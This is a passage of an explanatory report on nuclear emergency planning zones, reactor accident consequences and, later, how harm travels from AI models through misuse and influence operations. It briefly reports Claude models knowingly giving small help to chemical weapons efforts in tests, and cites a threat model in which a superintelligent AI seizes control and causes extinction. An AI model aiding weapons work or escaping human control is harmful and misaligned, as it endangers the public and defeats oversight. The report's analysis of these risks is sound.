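The doses calculated for real plants were lower than this. The task force collected the licensing calculations for 129 reactors and found a median thyroid dose of about 4 rem at 10 miles and a median whole-body dose of about 0.1 rem. No site exceeded the upper guides beyond 10 miles. About 30% of the reactors exceeded the lower thyroid guide there, although the calculations assumed poor weather and a plume travelling in a straight line.

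The task force then considered severe accidents, which the NRC called Class 9. In some of these, the core melts through the bottom of the containment and releases thousands of curies. Doses would generally stay below even the lower guides beyond about 10 miles. In the worst accidents, the containment bursts and releases hundreds of millions of curies straight into the air. People very far from the plant could then receive more than the guide doses, and those closest to it could die.

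For the likelihood of each kind of accident, the task force relied on the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which had put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. If a core did melt, the chance of exceeding the guide doses was about 70% at 2 miles, 40% at 5 miles and 30% at 10 miles. Combining the last figure with the chance of a core melt gives:

(1 ÷ 20,000) × 0.30 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor per year

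American plants would soon have operated for a total of about 500 reactor-years. Over that period, the chance of an accident that exceeded the guides outside the planning distances was roughly 1%. The task force warned that the core-melt estimate was very uncertain, so this figure is too.

The chance of exceeding the guides fell by only ten percentage points between 5 and 10 miles, which alone hardly explains why the zone should stop at 10. A better reason was the substantial drop, at about 10 miles, in the chance of receiving 50 rem, at which early illness begins, or 200 rem, at which serious early injuries begin. Collins and colleagues concluded that a 10-mile zone would cover the places where a design-basis accident could require action, and would greatly reduce early deaths and injuries in the worst accidents. By their own figures, though, nearly a third of core melts could require action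 outside the zone.

Food and water needed a larger zone, mainly because of milk. Cows graze over a wide area, and iodine-131 on the grass they eat passes into their milk. For the same concentration of iodine-131 in the air, the thyroid dose from drinking the milk was about 300 times the dose from breathing. After a core melt, the chance that an infant's thyroid would receive more than 10 rem from milk was about 80% at 10 miles and 40% at 25 miles.

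In 1978 the federal guide for milk was 10 rem, and on that basis the task force would have recommended a zone of about 25 miles. It chose 50 miles because it expected the Food and Drug Administration to advise farmers to move cows to stored feed at a projected dose of only 1.5 rem. The expected change in the guide doubled the zone's radius and quadrupled its area, although the reactor and the accident were the same. The task force added that the wind would probably shift before a plume had travelled 50 miles, and that much of the airborne material would already have fallen to the ground.

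### Protective action outside the zone

The task force did not expect anyone to evacuate the whole 10-mile-radius circle, about 314 square miles, at once, because a plume covers only a narrow strip. In a light wind of 2 miles an hour, a plume would take nearly an hour to reach someone two miles away, who could walk out of its path in about six minutes if warned and unobstructed. Planners prepare the whole circle because they cannot know the wind direction in advance and a plume may turn. Weather records showed an even chance of a significant wind shift within two to four hours anywhere in the country.

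Inside the zone, officials should know beforehand who is in charge, how to alert the public and when to recommend shelter or evacuation. They would need to act quickly because a large release could begin half an hour after the accident starts and travel 10 miles in one to four hours. The task force did not ask for special fallout shelters, stocks of protective equipment or public evacuation drills. It expected local planners to adjust the zone's boundary to fit roads, terrain, population and jurisdictional borders.

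Beyond 10 miles, Collins and colleagues expected officials to act "on an ad hoc basis", weighing the same considerations as they would inside that distance. Their glossary describes the zone as a place for best efforts, where no particular criteria must be met. For the exclusion area, by contrast, an applicant fails a licensing test if the calculated dose is too high. The 10-mile line is a judgement about how much to prepare in advance, and people outside it may still need protection.

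The NRC had not adopted these recommendations when the task force published them. The Three Mile Island accident happened a few months later, and the agency then revised its emergency requirements at Congress's urging, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). Zones of about 10 and 50 miles became standard for large American plants.

### Planned and improvised responses

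In 2013 the NRC published the *Emergency Preparedness Significance Quantification Process*, a computer study of how much an emergency plan reduces people's radiation exposure. Researchers from the agency and Sandia National Laboratories modelled two representative sites, with two severe accidents at each. They compared simulations in which the authorities followed a formal plan for a radiological emergency with simulations in which the authorities had only a general disaster plan and improvised the rest. The researchers simulated how people would join the roads and how fast traffic would move, then added up everyone's dose in person-rem. If a thousand people each receive one rem, the total is a thousand person-rem.

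The planned response gave a lower total in all four accidents. The researchers also tested what would happen if the plant notified local authorities late.

| | Planned response | Same response with late notification |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 178,000 person-rem | 212,000 person-rem |
| Site 2 | 1,650 person-rem | 3,900 person-rem |

An hour's delay raised the total dose at Site 1 by about 20%, or 34,000 person-rem. At Site 2, the late notification more than doubled the total but added only 2,250 person-rem. When the plan worked as intended, the total at Site 1 was more than a hundred times that at Site 2. Preparation reduced the dose in these simulations, but the plant, the accident and the surroundings together made a far larger difference.

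These are 95th-percentile results, so the total dose would be higher in only about one simulated case in twenty. The researchers used data from real places but cautioned that the results did not describe any specific site. The comparison covers only radiation, so it leaves out deaths and injuries from the evacuation.

### Zones scaled to the reactor

A 10-mile zone makes less sense for a reactor with a small fraction of the usual radioactive inventory. The NRC wrote 10 CFR 50.160 for such plants. The rule, now in force, lets applicants propose a zone that suits their design. It covers small modular reactors, reactors not cooled by ordinary water and some facilities that don't produce power. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC seeks public comment on SMR regulation*, the agency said when it proposed the rule that the zone's size would depend on how far from the plant doses could require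 protective action.

This uses the task force's dose calculation again, but for one plant at a time. If the dose is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power 1.5, a release ten times smaller shrinks a 10-mile radius to about 2.2 miles, and one a hundred times smaller shrinks it to about 0.46 miles. Nobody would live inside the smaller zone, because its radius is less than the median exclusion radius of 1978.

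A scaled zone is only as reliable as the source term used to calculate it. Under the same power law, an applicant who underestimated the release by a factor of ten would set the boundary at less than a quarter of the correct distance. The standard 10-mile zone is cruder, but it does not depend on whether each applicant has thought of every accident.

The NRC took a similar approach to siting in 10 CFR Part 53, a final rule approved in 2026 that applicants may use instead of the older licensing rules. *Subpart D—Siting Requirements* keeps the exclusion area, the low population zone and the population centre distance. It replaces the separate figures for the whole body and thyroid with a single limit of 25 rem total effective dose equivalent, which combines radiation from outside the body with a weighted dose from material taken in. A person on the exclusion area boundary must receive less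 than 25 rem in any two-hour period after the release begins, rather than only in the first two hours.

The larger change is that the NRC can approve a site closer to a town than the old minimum distance, one and one-third times the radius of the low population zone, after comparing the risks to society with the benefits. Applicants can still use the old distance. Areas of low population density are still generally preferred, but safety, environmental, economic or other factors may make a denser site acceptable. *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, attributes this flexibility to advanced reactors' smaller size and lower chance of releasing radioactive material.

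Under the old distance rule, an applicant measures how far the reactor is from a town and checks whether that distance is sufficient, without having to estimate the total harm to the town. Comparing the risks to society with the benefits requires estimating how many people an accident could affect, how badly and how often, and then deciding what benefit would justify that risk. The 25 rem limit is not enough to make this comparison because it applies to one person at a time.

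### The proposals of July 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed extending both kinds of flexibility to many more reactors. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is part of a rewrite of the agency's regulations that President Trump ordered in May 2025. The NRC published the proposed rule in the Federal Register on 16 July and took comments until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

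A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a non-profit that supports nuclear power, gave 29 December as the date for the final version. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to consider it around the end of the year or early in 2027. In late October the agency finalised a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor programmes. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that this was the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the president's order.

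The existing rules and the proposed changes compare as follows.

| Subject | Rules in force | Proposal of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a site | Every new stationary power reactor follows the same detailed criteria in Part 100, whatever its size | Lower-consequence "Tier 1" reactors could use less prescriptive criteria, while "Tier 2" reactors would keep the detailed ones |
| Building near towns | Only Part 53 offers the comparison of society's risks and benefits | Part 100 would offer it too |
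| Scaled planning zones | Available under 10 CFR 50.160 to small modular reactors, other new types and some non-power facilities | Available to all reactors |

The NRC would keep its preference for thinly populated areas. It has not yet written the guidance for weighing the risks to society against the benefits. That guidance would matter a great deal, because an applicant who counted only early deaths could reach a very different answer for the same site than one who also counted later cancers and the loss of homes and farmland.

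The biggest change to emergency planning is for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, which 10 CFR 50.160 does not currently cover. The NRC's announcement of 1 July 2026 described zones "tailored to each facility's design". The agency would still need reasonable assurance that the authorities can and will protect people in an emergency, but it would relax some requirements for exercises before a plant opens, public alert systems and changes to emergency plans. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that officials could still extend their response beyond the zone if conditions required it.

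The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, supported many of that summer's proposals but wanted guardrails to protect public health and the environment. It also asked the NRC to publish what its staff send to the commissioners and how the commissioners vote. Longstreth and colleagues prefer narrow adjustments to sweeping change, partly because they fear too much reform could damage public confidence in nuclear safety.

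Together, the siting and planning proposals could also increase the harm from a calculation error. An applicant could use a small calculated release to justify both a site nearer a town and a smaller planning zone. If the calculated release was too low, more people would live close to the plant and fewer of them would be covered by a detailed plan. Officials could still act outside the zone, but they would have to improvise more of the response, and improvisation led to higher doses in all four accidents that the NRC modelled in 2013.

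## Where reactor accident consequences exceed the planning limits

A severe accident can do harm far beyond the 10-mile planning zone. American officials knew this before the country had any commercial nuclear power plants. In 1957 Congress was considering a law under which the government would pay part of the damages after a reactor accident, and it wanted to know how large the damages could be. The Atomic Energy Commission answered in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its report number, WASH-740.

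Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a hypothetical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about a seventh as much as the one in the iodine example. It had run for 180 days and stood about 30 miles from a major city. They calculated the effects of three accidents in different weather and with radioactive particles of different sizes.

| Assumed accident | Deaths | Injuries |
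|---|---|---|
| Fission products leave the core but stay in the containment | None likely | None likely |
| The gases, the iodine and 1% of the strontium reach the open air | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Half of all the fission products reach the open air | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

If a scenario assumes that half the fission products escape, the true release can be at most twice as large. Yet the estimated deaths from that one release ranged from zero to 3,400, and the estimated property damage ranged from $500,000 to $7 billion. The researchers warned that a combination of very bad conditions could do even more damage, but they gave no upper limit because they had no way to calculate one. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the worst case affected 150,000 square miles. A circle of that area has a radius of nearly 220 miles, more than four times the radius of the 50-mile zone that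 planners later adopted for food and water.

The AEC's main reassurance was that such an accident was extremely unlikely. The few experts willing to guess put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and the Brookhaven researchers admitted they could not demonstrate any basis for these numbers.

In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update to WASH-740. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the results were worse because reactors had become larger and held more fission products, and that the AEC did not publish them. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in property damage.

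Until the mid-1960s, nuclear experts could reply that the containment would hold. In 1966 the AEC's advisers recognised that the molten core of a large reactor might burn through its vessel and breach the containment too. Wellock quotes Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as saying that experts could no longer count on the containment to reduce the consequences of even the worst accident to zero. They had to concede that a disaster was possible and argue that it was too unlikely to make reactors unsafe.

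The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) tried to supply the missing probabilities. It estimated that the largest accident it considered would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and force everyone out of 290 square miles, with a chance of about one in a billion per reactor per year. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *All About Meltdowns*, a campaign group's digest of the study, also lists 45,000 later cancer deaths. Fierce criticism of the study's data and its comparisons with other risks led the NRC to partly reject it in 1979. The study had nevertheless identified weaknesses that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island that year.

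### Releases at Chernobyl and Fukushima

Two accidents have since released large amounts of radioactive material from power reactors. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, an explosion in April 1986 destroyed a reactor that had no Western-style containment, and the core burned and released material for about ten days. At Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, a tsunami in March 2011 cut off the power for cooling, and three cores melted inside containments that leaked but did not burst open. The estimates below, converted to curies, come largely from UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation.

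| | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 in the damaged cores | 86 million curies | 160 million curies |
| Share released to the air | About 55% | 2% to 8% |
| Caesium-137 in the damaged cores | 7.6 million curies | 19 million curies |
| Share released to the air | About 30% | 1% to 3% |
| First large evacuation zone | 30 kilometres | 20 kilometres |
| Later evacuation or relocation | Hot spots about 200 kilometres away | Up to about 50 kilometres to the north-west |
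| Example of a distant restriction | Sheep farms in Britain, over 2,000 kilometres away | Tap water for infants in Tokyo, over 200 kilometres away |

Fukushima's three cores held more than twice as much caesium as Chernobyl's one, but released far less of it. This is good evidence that even badly damaged barriers limit releases. The wind also reduced the fallout on land by carrying most of the Fukushima release out over the Pacific.

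The evacuations at Chernobyl and Fukushima both extended beyond a simple circle around the plant. Rain brought down caesium in patches, and some places far from Chernobyl were more contaminated than others much closer. The distances at which governments acted also depended on the limits that officials chose. During the Fukushima accident, the American government advised its citizens within 50 miles of the plant to leave, although the corresponding evacuation planning zone around an American reactor was only 10 miles. After Chernobyl, Britain restricted the sale of sheep whose meat exceeded a set level of caesium, and did not lift the last of these restrictions until 2012.

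### Used fuel and the full inventory

Every year or two, operators move some of the fuel from the core to a deep pool of water, which cools it and blocks the radiation. The pool can hold more caesium-137 than the core, and caesium-137 does much of the lasting damage to land. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* describes the fission products in the core as by far the plant's largest radioactive inventory. This is right when measured in total curies, because a working core is full of short-lived radioactive substances.

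Suppose a pool holds five cores' worth of fuel that came out ten years ago on average. The core of a 1,000-megawatt plant contains about 4.7 million curies of caesium-137, so the pool contains roughly:

5 × 4.7 million × (1/2)^(10/30) ≈ 19 million curies

This is about four times the amount in the core, and probably an underestimate, because spent fuel has built up more caesium than the average fuel still in the reactor. Almost all of the iodine-131 has decayed. At many plants the pool is also outside the containment, so there would be fewer barriers to a release if the pool lost its water and the fuel caught fire.

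The *Reactor Safety Study* judged releases from stored fuel to be quite unlikely, and small compared with those from a melted core. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that plant risk assessments counted only core damage, even though the fuel in the pools was a serious hazard. Later NRC work gives the objection some support. Around 2000, agency staff calculated the effects of an accident in the fuel pool of a closed plant, assuming the population density around a site in Virginia. They expected less than one early death, but 2,000 to 7,000 cancer deaths within 100 miles.

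At Fukushima, the pool beside the fourth reactor held more than 1,300 used fuel assemblies, including the full core recently unloaded from the reactor, and for several days nobody could tell whether the pool still had water. The head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario for the prime minister. In it, further releases might require compulsory relocation out to 170 kilometres and allow for voluntary departures out to 250 kilometres, an area that includes Tokyo. The pool had not run dry, partly because water had leaked into it from the space above the reactor.

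Stored waste has also caused a serious accident. In 1957, tanks of reprocessing waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. According to *Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (Bodansky 2004), the authorities reportedly evacuated 10,730 people. A count that covers only reactor cores therefore misses some of the largest possible releases.

### Early injury

A physical limit on the release is most effective at limiting early radiation injury, which includes the sickness, burns and deaths that follow a high dose within days or weeks. These injuries occur only above a threshold dose, and because the dose falls with distance, they cannot occur far enough from the reactor.

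At Chernobyl, doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 people, all plant staff or emergency workers, and 28 of them died within months. None of the 49,000 residents of Pripyat, about three kilometres away, developed it, although the authorities waited until the day after the explosion to evacuate the town. Nobody developed it at Fukushima. WASH-740 shows that a different wind and a slower evacuation could have made such accidents much worse, but the early deaths would still have been in a limited area around the plant.

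### Cancer and the linear no-threshold model

Cancer is harder to confine to an area. Regulators generally estimate it with the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which the added chance of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. If everyone faces the same risk per rem, r, the expected number of deaths depends only on the sum of their doses:

deaths = r × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The sum is the collective dose, measured in person-rem. A common value for r is about 0.0005 deaths per person-rem. Bodansky's figures put the collective dose from the Kyshtym explosion at about 250,000 person-rem, which implies about 125 deaths. For a given collective dose, the model predicts the same number of deaths whether a few people receive sizeable doses or millions receive tiny ones. In the examples below, the last column assumes that 20% of people die of solid cancers anyway, the proportion that the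 Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* gives for the United States.

| People exposed | Dose to each | Collective dose | Added cancer deaths | Other solid-cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 rem | 100,000 person-rem | 50 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.1 rem | 100,000 person-rem | 50 | 200,000 |
| 10 million | 0.01 rem | 100,000 person-rem | 50 | 2 million |

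In the largest group, chance would typically shift the number of cancer deaths by more than 1,000, so no study could detect another 50. The evidence that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose is reasonably good down to about 10 rem. Below that, smoking, diet and ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly hide any effect, and cells may repair some of the damage. An analyst who leaves out all doses below 1 rem would count no deaths in the two larger groups. This amounts to assuming a threshold below which radiation causes no cancer, which nobody has established either.

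Collective dose has no natural cutoff distance. With the plume widths that the AEC used in 1962 and an evenly spread population, the collective dose within a distance R of the plant grows in proportion to R^0.25. Counting doses out to 1,000 miles instead of 10 would therefore roughly triple the total, even though nobody in the added area might receive a dose large enough to notice. This is only a rough guide, because real plumes lose material as they travel and winds change direction.

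Published estimates of deaths from Chernobyl differ largely because they cover different populations. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 or so most exposed people. The World Health Organization's estimate is about 9,000 when it includes some five million people in less contaminated districts. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues at the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated about 16,000 deaths across most of Europe by 2065, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most regulators follow, warns against calculating deaths from trivial doses to very large populations.

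Thyroid cancer was the one effect that stood out from the background, because it is rare in young people and children around Chernobyl drank milk containing iodine-131. Nearly 20,000 people who were under 18 at the time of the accident were diagnosed with it between 1991 and 2015, and UNSCEAR attributes about a quarter of these cases to radiation. Few of these patients have died. Even this toll was partly due to the official response, since prompt restrictions on milk would have prevented many of the cancers.

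President Trump's May 2025 order also told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the LNT model. The rule that the agency proposed in July 2026 keeps the model but would drop a principle based on it, that exposures should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. Operators currently have to make reasonable efforts to reduce even doses that are already within the limits. The NRC argues that this requirement has no clear stopping point and that companies have spent too much on avoiding very small doses. Under the proposal, the required precautions would depend on how large a worker's dose might be. The main dose limits would stay, although the agency could allow some exceptions.

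The NRC took comments until 31 August. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported in late July that the agency expected to finish the rule in the coming months. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) points out that the agency had confirmed the science behind the model while weakening the protections based on it. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. In their comments, several state attorneys general (2026) called the scale and speed of the NRC's changes deeply concerning and noted that the agency had refused every request for more time. Whatever happens to ALARA, the calculation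 of collective dose after a severe accident would be the same.

### Evacuation, lost livelihoods and shutdowns

At Fukushima, most of the harm to the public came from what people did in response to the radiation. Such harm is human-mediated, meaning that whether it occurs or how severe it is depends on what people decide after the initial event.

More than 160,000 people left their homes. Japan's Reconstruction Agency counts over 2,300 "disaster-related deaths" in Fukushima Prefecture, more than the roughly 1,600 people the earthquake and tsunami killed directly there. Local panels linked these deaths to the disaster's aftermath, such as when patients lost their care or people fell ill in shelters. About nine in ten of those who died this way were over 65. The count doesn't separate people who fled radiation from those who had lost their homes to the tsunami. Miyagi and Iwate, the prefectures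 the tsunami hit hardest, recorded about 930 and 470 such deaths, which suggests that the nuclear evacuation accounts for much of Fukushima's higher figure, but not all.

Critics still disagree about how many of these deaths were avoidable, partly because they disagree about which decision was wrong. Philip Thomas and colleagues compared the cost of relocation with the life expectancy it saved, and concluded in 2017 that radiation had not justified relocating anyone from Fukushima for the long term. On that view, most of the deaths that followed from long displacement were avoidable. But the comparison uses doses that nobody knew in the first week, when three reactors were failing and officials were worried about the fuel pool. UNSCEAR estimated that evacuation spared some adults up to about 5 rem and some infants up to about 75 rad to the thyroid. Under the LNT model, 5 rem adds about a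 quarter of a percentage point to an adult's chance of dying from cancer. A long bus journey without medical care was plainly more dangerous than that for a frail person of 85, but the case for evacuating an infant was much stronger.

How the authorities moved people also mattered. In 2013, Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that the death rate among residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma was 2.7 times as high after evacuation as before. At one home the rate nearly tripled, while at another it did not rise. The difference was probably due to the quality of care during and after the move. The distance travelled did not explain it. Better preparation could therefore have saved many lives without leaving anyone in the zone, although there is no agreed estimate of how many.

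In a survey the following winter, nearly 15% of adult evacuees reported severe psychological distress, compared with about 3% of the general population. Farmers and fishermen lost customers, sometimes for food that met every radiation limit. In 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation, decontamination and waste storage at about 15 trillion yen, or $100 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. That is more than the $7 billion in WASH-740's worst case, even after adjusting for inflation, although Fukushima released only a few per cent of its caesium and caused no early radiation deaths.

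Other effects came from reactor shutdowns elsewhere and did not depend on where the plume went. Japan shut down all its other reactors for months or years, and Germany closed eight of its 17 within months and the rest by 2023. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices after Japan's shutdown led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues attributed about 1,100 deaths a year to air pollution from the power stations that replaced Germany's reactors. Both figures depend on models of what would have happened without the shutdowns. No one could have predicted these deaths from a source term, because they depended on voters, ministers and fuel markets.

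### How much of the contrast with AI survives

The amount of radioactive material in a reactor limits the possible release and the early radiation injuries it can cause. It only partly limits cancer deaths, because the collective dose is finite but estimates of the resulting deaths can differf severalfold. Evacuation deaths, economic losses and reactor shutdowns elsewhere have no such limit, since even a small release can set them off and they have no fixed relation to the inventory. Their size depends on what people do, as does the size of the AI harms that worry legislators.

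A regulator can still use the part of the calculation that is reliable. Knowing roughly how far from the reactor early deaths could occur is enough to refuse a site in the middle of a city, even if nobody can predict the price of electricity after an accident. Contaminated land also stays where it is, so officials can measure it and reconsider a bad evacuation order, and people's reactions, however damaging, do not increase the amount of caesium.

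Human decisions complicate a reactor regulator's work only after a release whose maximum size is known. With a general-purpose AI model, they can matter much earlier, because there may be no injury unless a user chooses to attack someone. Other users can repeat the attack with the same model, since using the model doesn't deplete it.

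## How harm travels from an AI model through people and systems

An AI model produces text, images, code or commands, which can injure people only through a further step. A person may use the output in an attack, an audience may believe it, or a computer may carry it out. Each route is a harm pathway, the chain of steps from a model's capability or action to injury or loss.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps pathways for six kinds of catastrophe, each leading from a hazard through an event to a consequence.

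| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with relevant capabilities | Someone releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattack | A model with offensive capabilities | Someone carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure or supply chains, or more international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction |
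| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental damage | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Use of carbon-intensive energy rises | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unstable relations between countries | Almost anything could set it off | War |

For the first four risks, Chin treats the model's capability as the hazard, although that capability may also be useful. Chin then uses flowcharts to trace one example of each risk and show where a safeguard could interrupt it. For instance, a developer might limit what a biological design tool can do, or a health service might prepare for a pandemic.

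The maps help with Kaplan and Garrick's first question, what can go wrong. Chin did not try to answer the other two, so the maps include no probabilities or severities. The three-part summaries also have no separate entry for exposure, which in the chlorine tank example depended on the wind and on where people were. Exposure also determines whether the release of a biological agent kills ten people or a million.

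### Help for a person who intends harm

A model can give someone an explanation, a plan or a piece of code. To cause harm, that person must also want to hurt people, understand the answer, obtain the materials and reach the victims. In Chin's example, a malicious person uses a design tool to help design, produce and release a biological agent, and the attempt can fail at any of these stages.

The American anthrax attacks of 2001, which Chin uses as a precedent, killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the attacker had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store highly purified spores. A chatbot might have supplied some of that knowledge, but not the equipment or the hands-on experience.

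Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's chance of success or the damage done. Its size depends on which step was holding the person back. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the chance of completing each one does not depend on the others. The figures below are invented.

| Help from the model | Planning | Materials | Production | Delivery | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
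| None | 50% | 20% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |
| A perfect plan | 100% | 20% | 5% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Good advice on production | 50% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| The same advice, but no supplier will sell | 50% | 0 | 50% | 40% | 0 |

A perfect plan only doubles the chance of success, because planning is not the main difficulty. Help with the hardest step multiplies the chance by ten. If suppliers firmly refuse, the chance falls to zero. Real attackers can also retry a failed step, so a single obstacle is less reliable than it appears in the table.

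The expected harm also depends on how many people try:

expected harm = N × p × x

Here N is the number of people who attempt an attack, p is the average chance of success and x is the average harm from a success. A model could raise N by persuading more people that an attack is feasible, p by helping some of them through a difficult step, or x by suggesting a more damaging target. A developer can test parts of p, but no test of the model can show how many people want to commit mass murder, which N depends on.

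In 2025 the evidence on biological uplift was divided. Chin cited one review that found little evidence that publicly available language models significantly increased the risk, and another analysis that found recent models could give a motivated person significant guidance. Chin thought the danger was clearer when someone combined a language model with specialised biological tools. Models have improved a great deal since, so the review's finding may no longer hold.

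A capable model might still refuse to help, but there is evidence that refusals sometimes fail. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that in some tests, where the models operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help to chemical weapons efforts. This does not show how much closer the help would have brought anyone to a working weapon.

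If an attack succeeds, the size of the harm depends on the weapon, the place and the response. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the number of people who can fall ill depends mostly on how much the attacker releases and who breathes it in. A contagious disease can infect people who were nowhere near the release. Chin classes the reach of these weapons as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the chain of activity, which is hard to reconcile with a pandemic.

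Cyberattacks face fewer obstacles, because the attacker needs no laboratory and can be in another country. Chin notes that, in theory, AI agents could carry out the whole attack. The harm depends largely on the target. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, because its makers had designed it for that kind of equipment.

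### Output that reaches an audience

A propagandist can use an AI model to write a false story or forge a document, but it does little harm until people read it and seldom gets far unless they repeat it. Editors, journalists and politicians decide whether to pass it on, and often add something of their own. It stops spreading if an editor rejects it or readers ignore it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. The company rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a campaign that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for one that leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence. The ratings below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*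 (2026).

| Campaign | Main route to the public | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in Latin America | A front research centre, forged documents and planted stories | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines | 4 |
| Iranian comments | Batches of social media comments | 2 |

The Russian operation was the first level 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. Its operators wrote in internal reports that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event, and a Polish outlet then covered the story. A far-right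 Polish member of the European Parliament later suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

The hoax grew as people acted on it. A school turned an email into an event, journalists made the event news in two countries, and a politician responded to the news with a proposal. None of them needed an AI model to do this, or had to know that Russians were involved. The story spread in Poland because many Poles already had strong feelings about Bandera, and no test of ChatGPT could have measured those feelings.

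The campaign with the widest reach is also weak evidence of uplift, because it is unclear how much the model contributed. OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases it did not see them using it to create campaign material, though they did use it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, seem to have written much of the front centre's published research themselves.

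The Iranian operation is better evidence. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors, and about a dozen outlets published the articles, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write such convincing English. The operators also used ChatGPT for social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The articles had to get past an editor, or at least onto an established site, where readers were more likely to take them seriously.

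Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI helped propagandists with volume and translation but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). The operations that OpenAI exposed in spring 2024 scored no higher than 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Nimmo's point still fits the Iranian comments well, but it fits the articles less well because better writing helped to get them published.

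Audiences have ignored many other campaigns. In June 2026 OpenAI described accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and found no evidence that the campaign had reached a wider public. In August OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign with its own website, misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. It seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise describes AI-enabled operations that mass-produce poor material and get very little engagement.

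Even the reach of a campaign is hard to establish. The Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, which made them look more successful to their superiors. OpenAI found that media partnerships that had counted towards the rating of an earlier Russian campaign, Stop News, were probably fictional. The scale also measures how far a story travelled, which is only loosely related to how much harm it did. A campaign can earn a 5 for a politician's remark that is forgotten in a week. Rumours can also get people killed without spreading beyond one town.

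### Actions on software and institutions

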